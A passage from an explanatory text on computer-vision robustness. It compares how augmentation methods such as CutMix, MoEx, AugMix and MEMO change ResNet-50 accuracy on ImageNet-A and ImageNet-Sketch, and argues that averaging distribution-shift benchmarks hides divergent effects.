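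MoEx and CutMix look even worse on sketches given how much they improved ImageNet accuracy. They raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.13% to 79.04%. Based on the slope of the line fitted earlier to five ImageNet classifiers, that improvement should have raised sketch accuracy to about 28%, but it stayed at 24%. The same calculation for MEMO predicts a gain of about 1.4 points on sketches, but the actual gain was 3.5 points.

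A plausible explanation is that each method helps with the difficulty it imitates. CutMix puts parts of two objects in one frame, and many ImageNet-A photographs are cluttered. DeepAugment and AugMix change colours and surface detail, which drawings lack. Results for repainted photographs fit this pattern, since training on them barely raised ImageNet-A scores for Hendrycks and colleagues, while models trained only on such images had higher sketch accuracy in Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison. But none of these experiments isolates the cause, because each method changes several things about the training images at once.

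Other changes, such as training on web images, raise scores on both tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results suggest that the photographs among these images help on ImageNet-A and the drawings help on ImageNet-Sketch, so the two scores may rise for different reasons.

These results are evidence against treating robustness as a single property. Papers on CLIP still tend to group the tests together. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) places ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch in one category, natural distribution shifts, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses them alongside ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2 as standard benchmarks for distribution shift. Many papers also report an average over such tests, which can hide large changes in the individual scores. For ResNet-50, averaging over zoomed-in crops raises accuracy by 6 points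 on ImageNet-A and lowers it by 5 on ImageNet-Sketch, but the mean of the two scores rises by only half a point.
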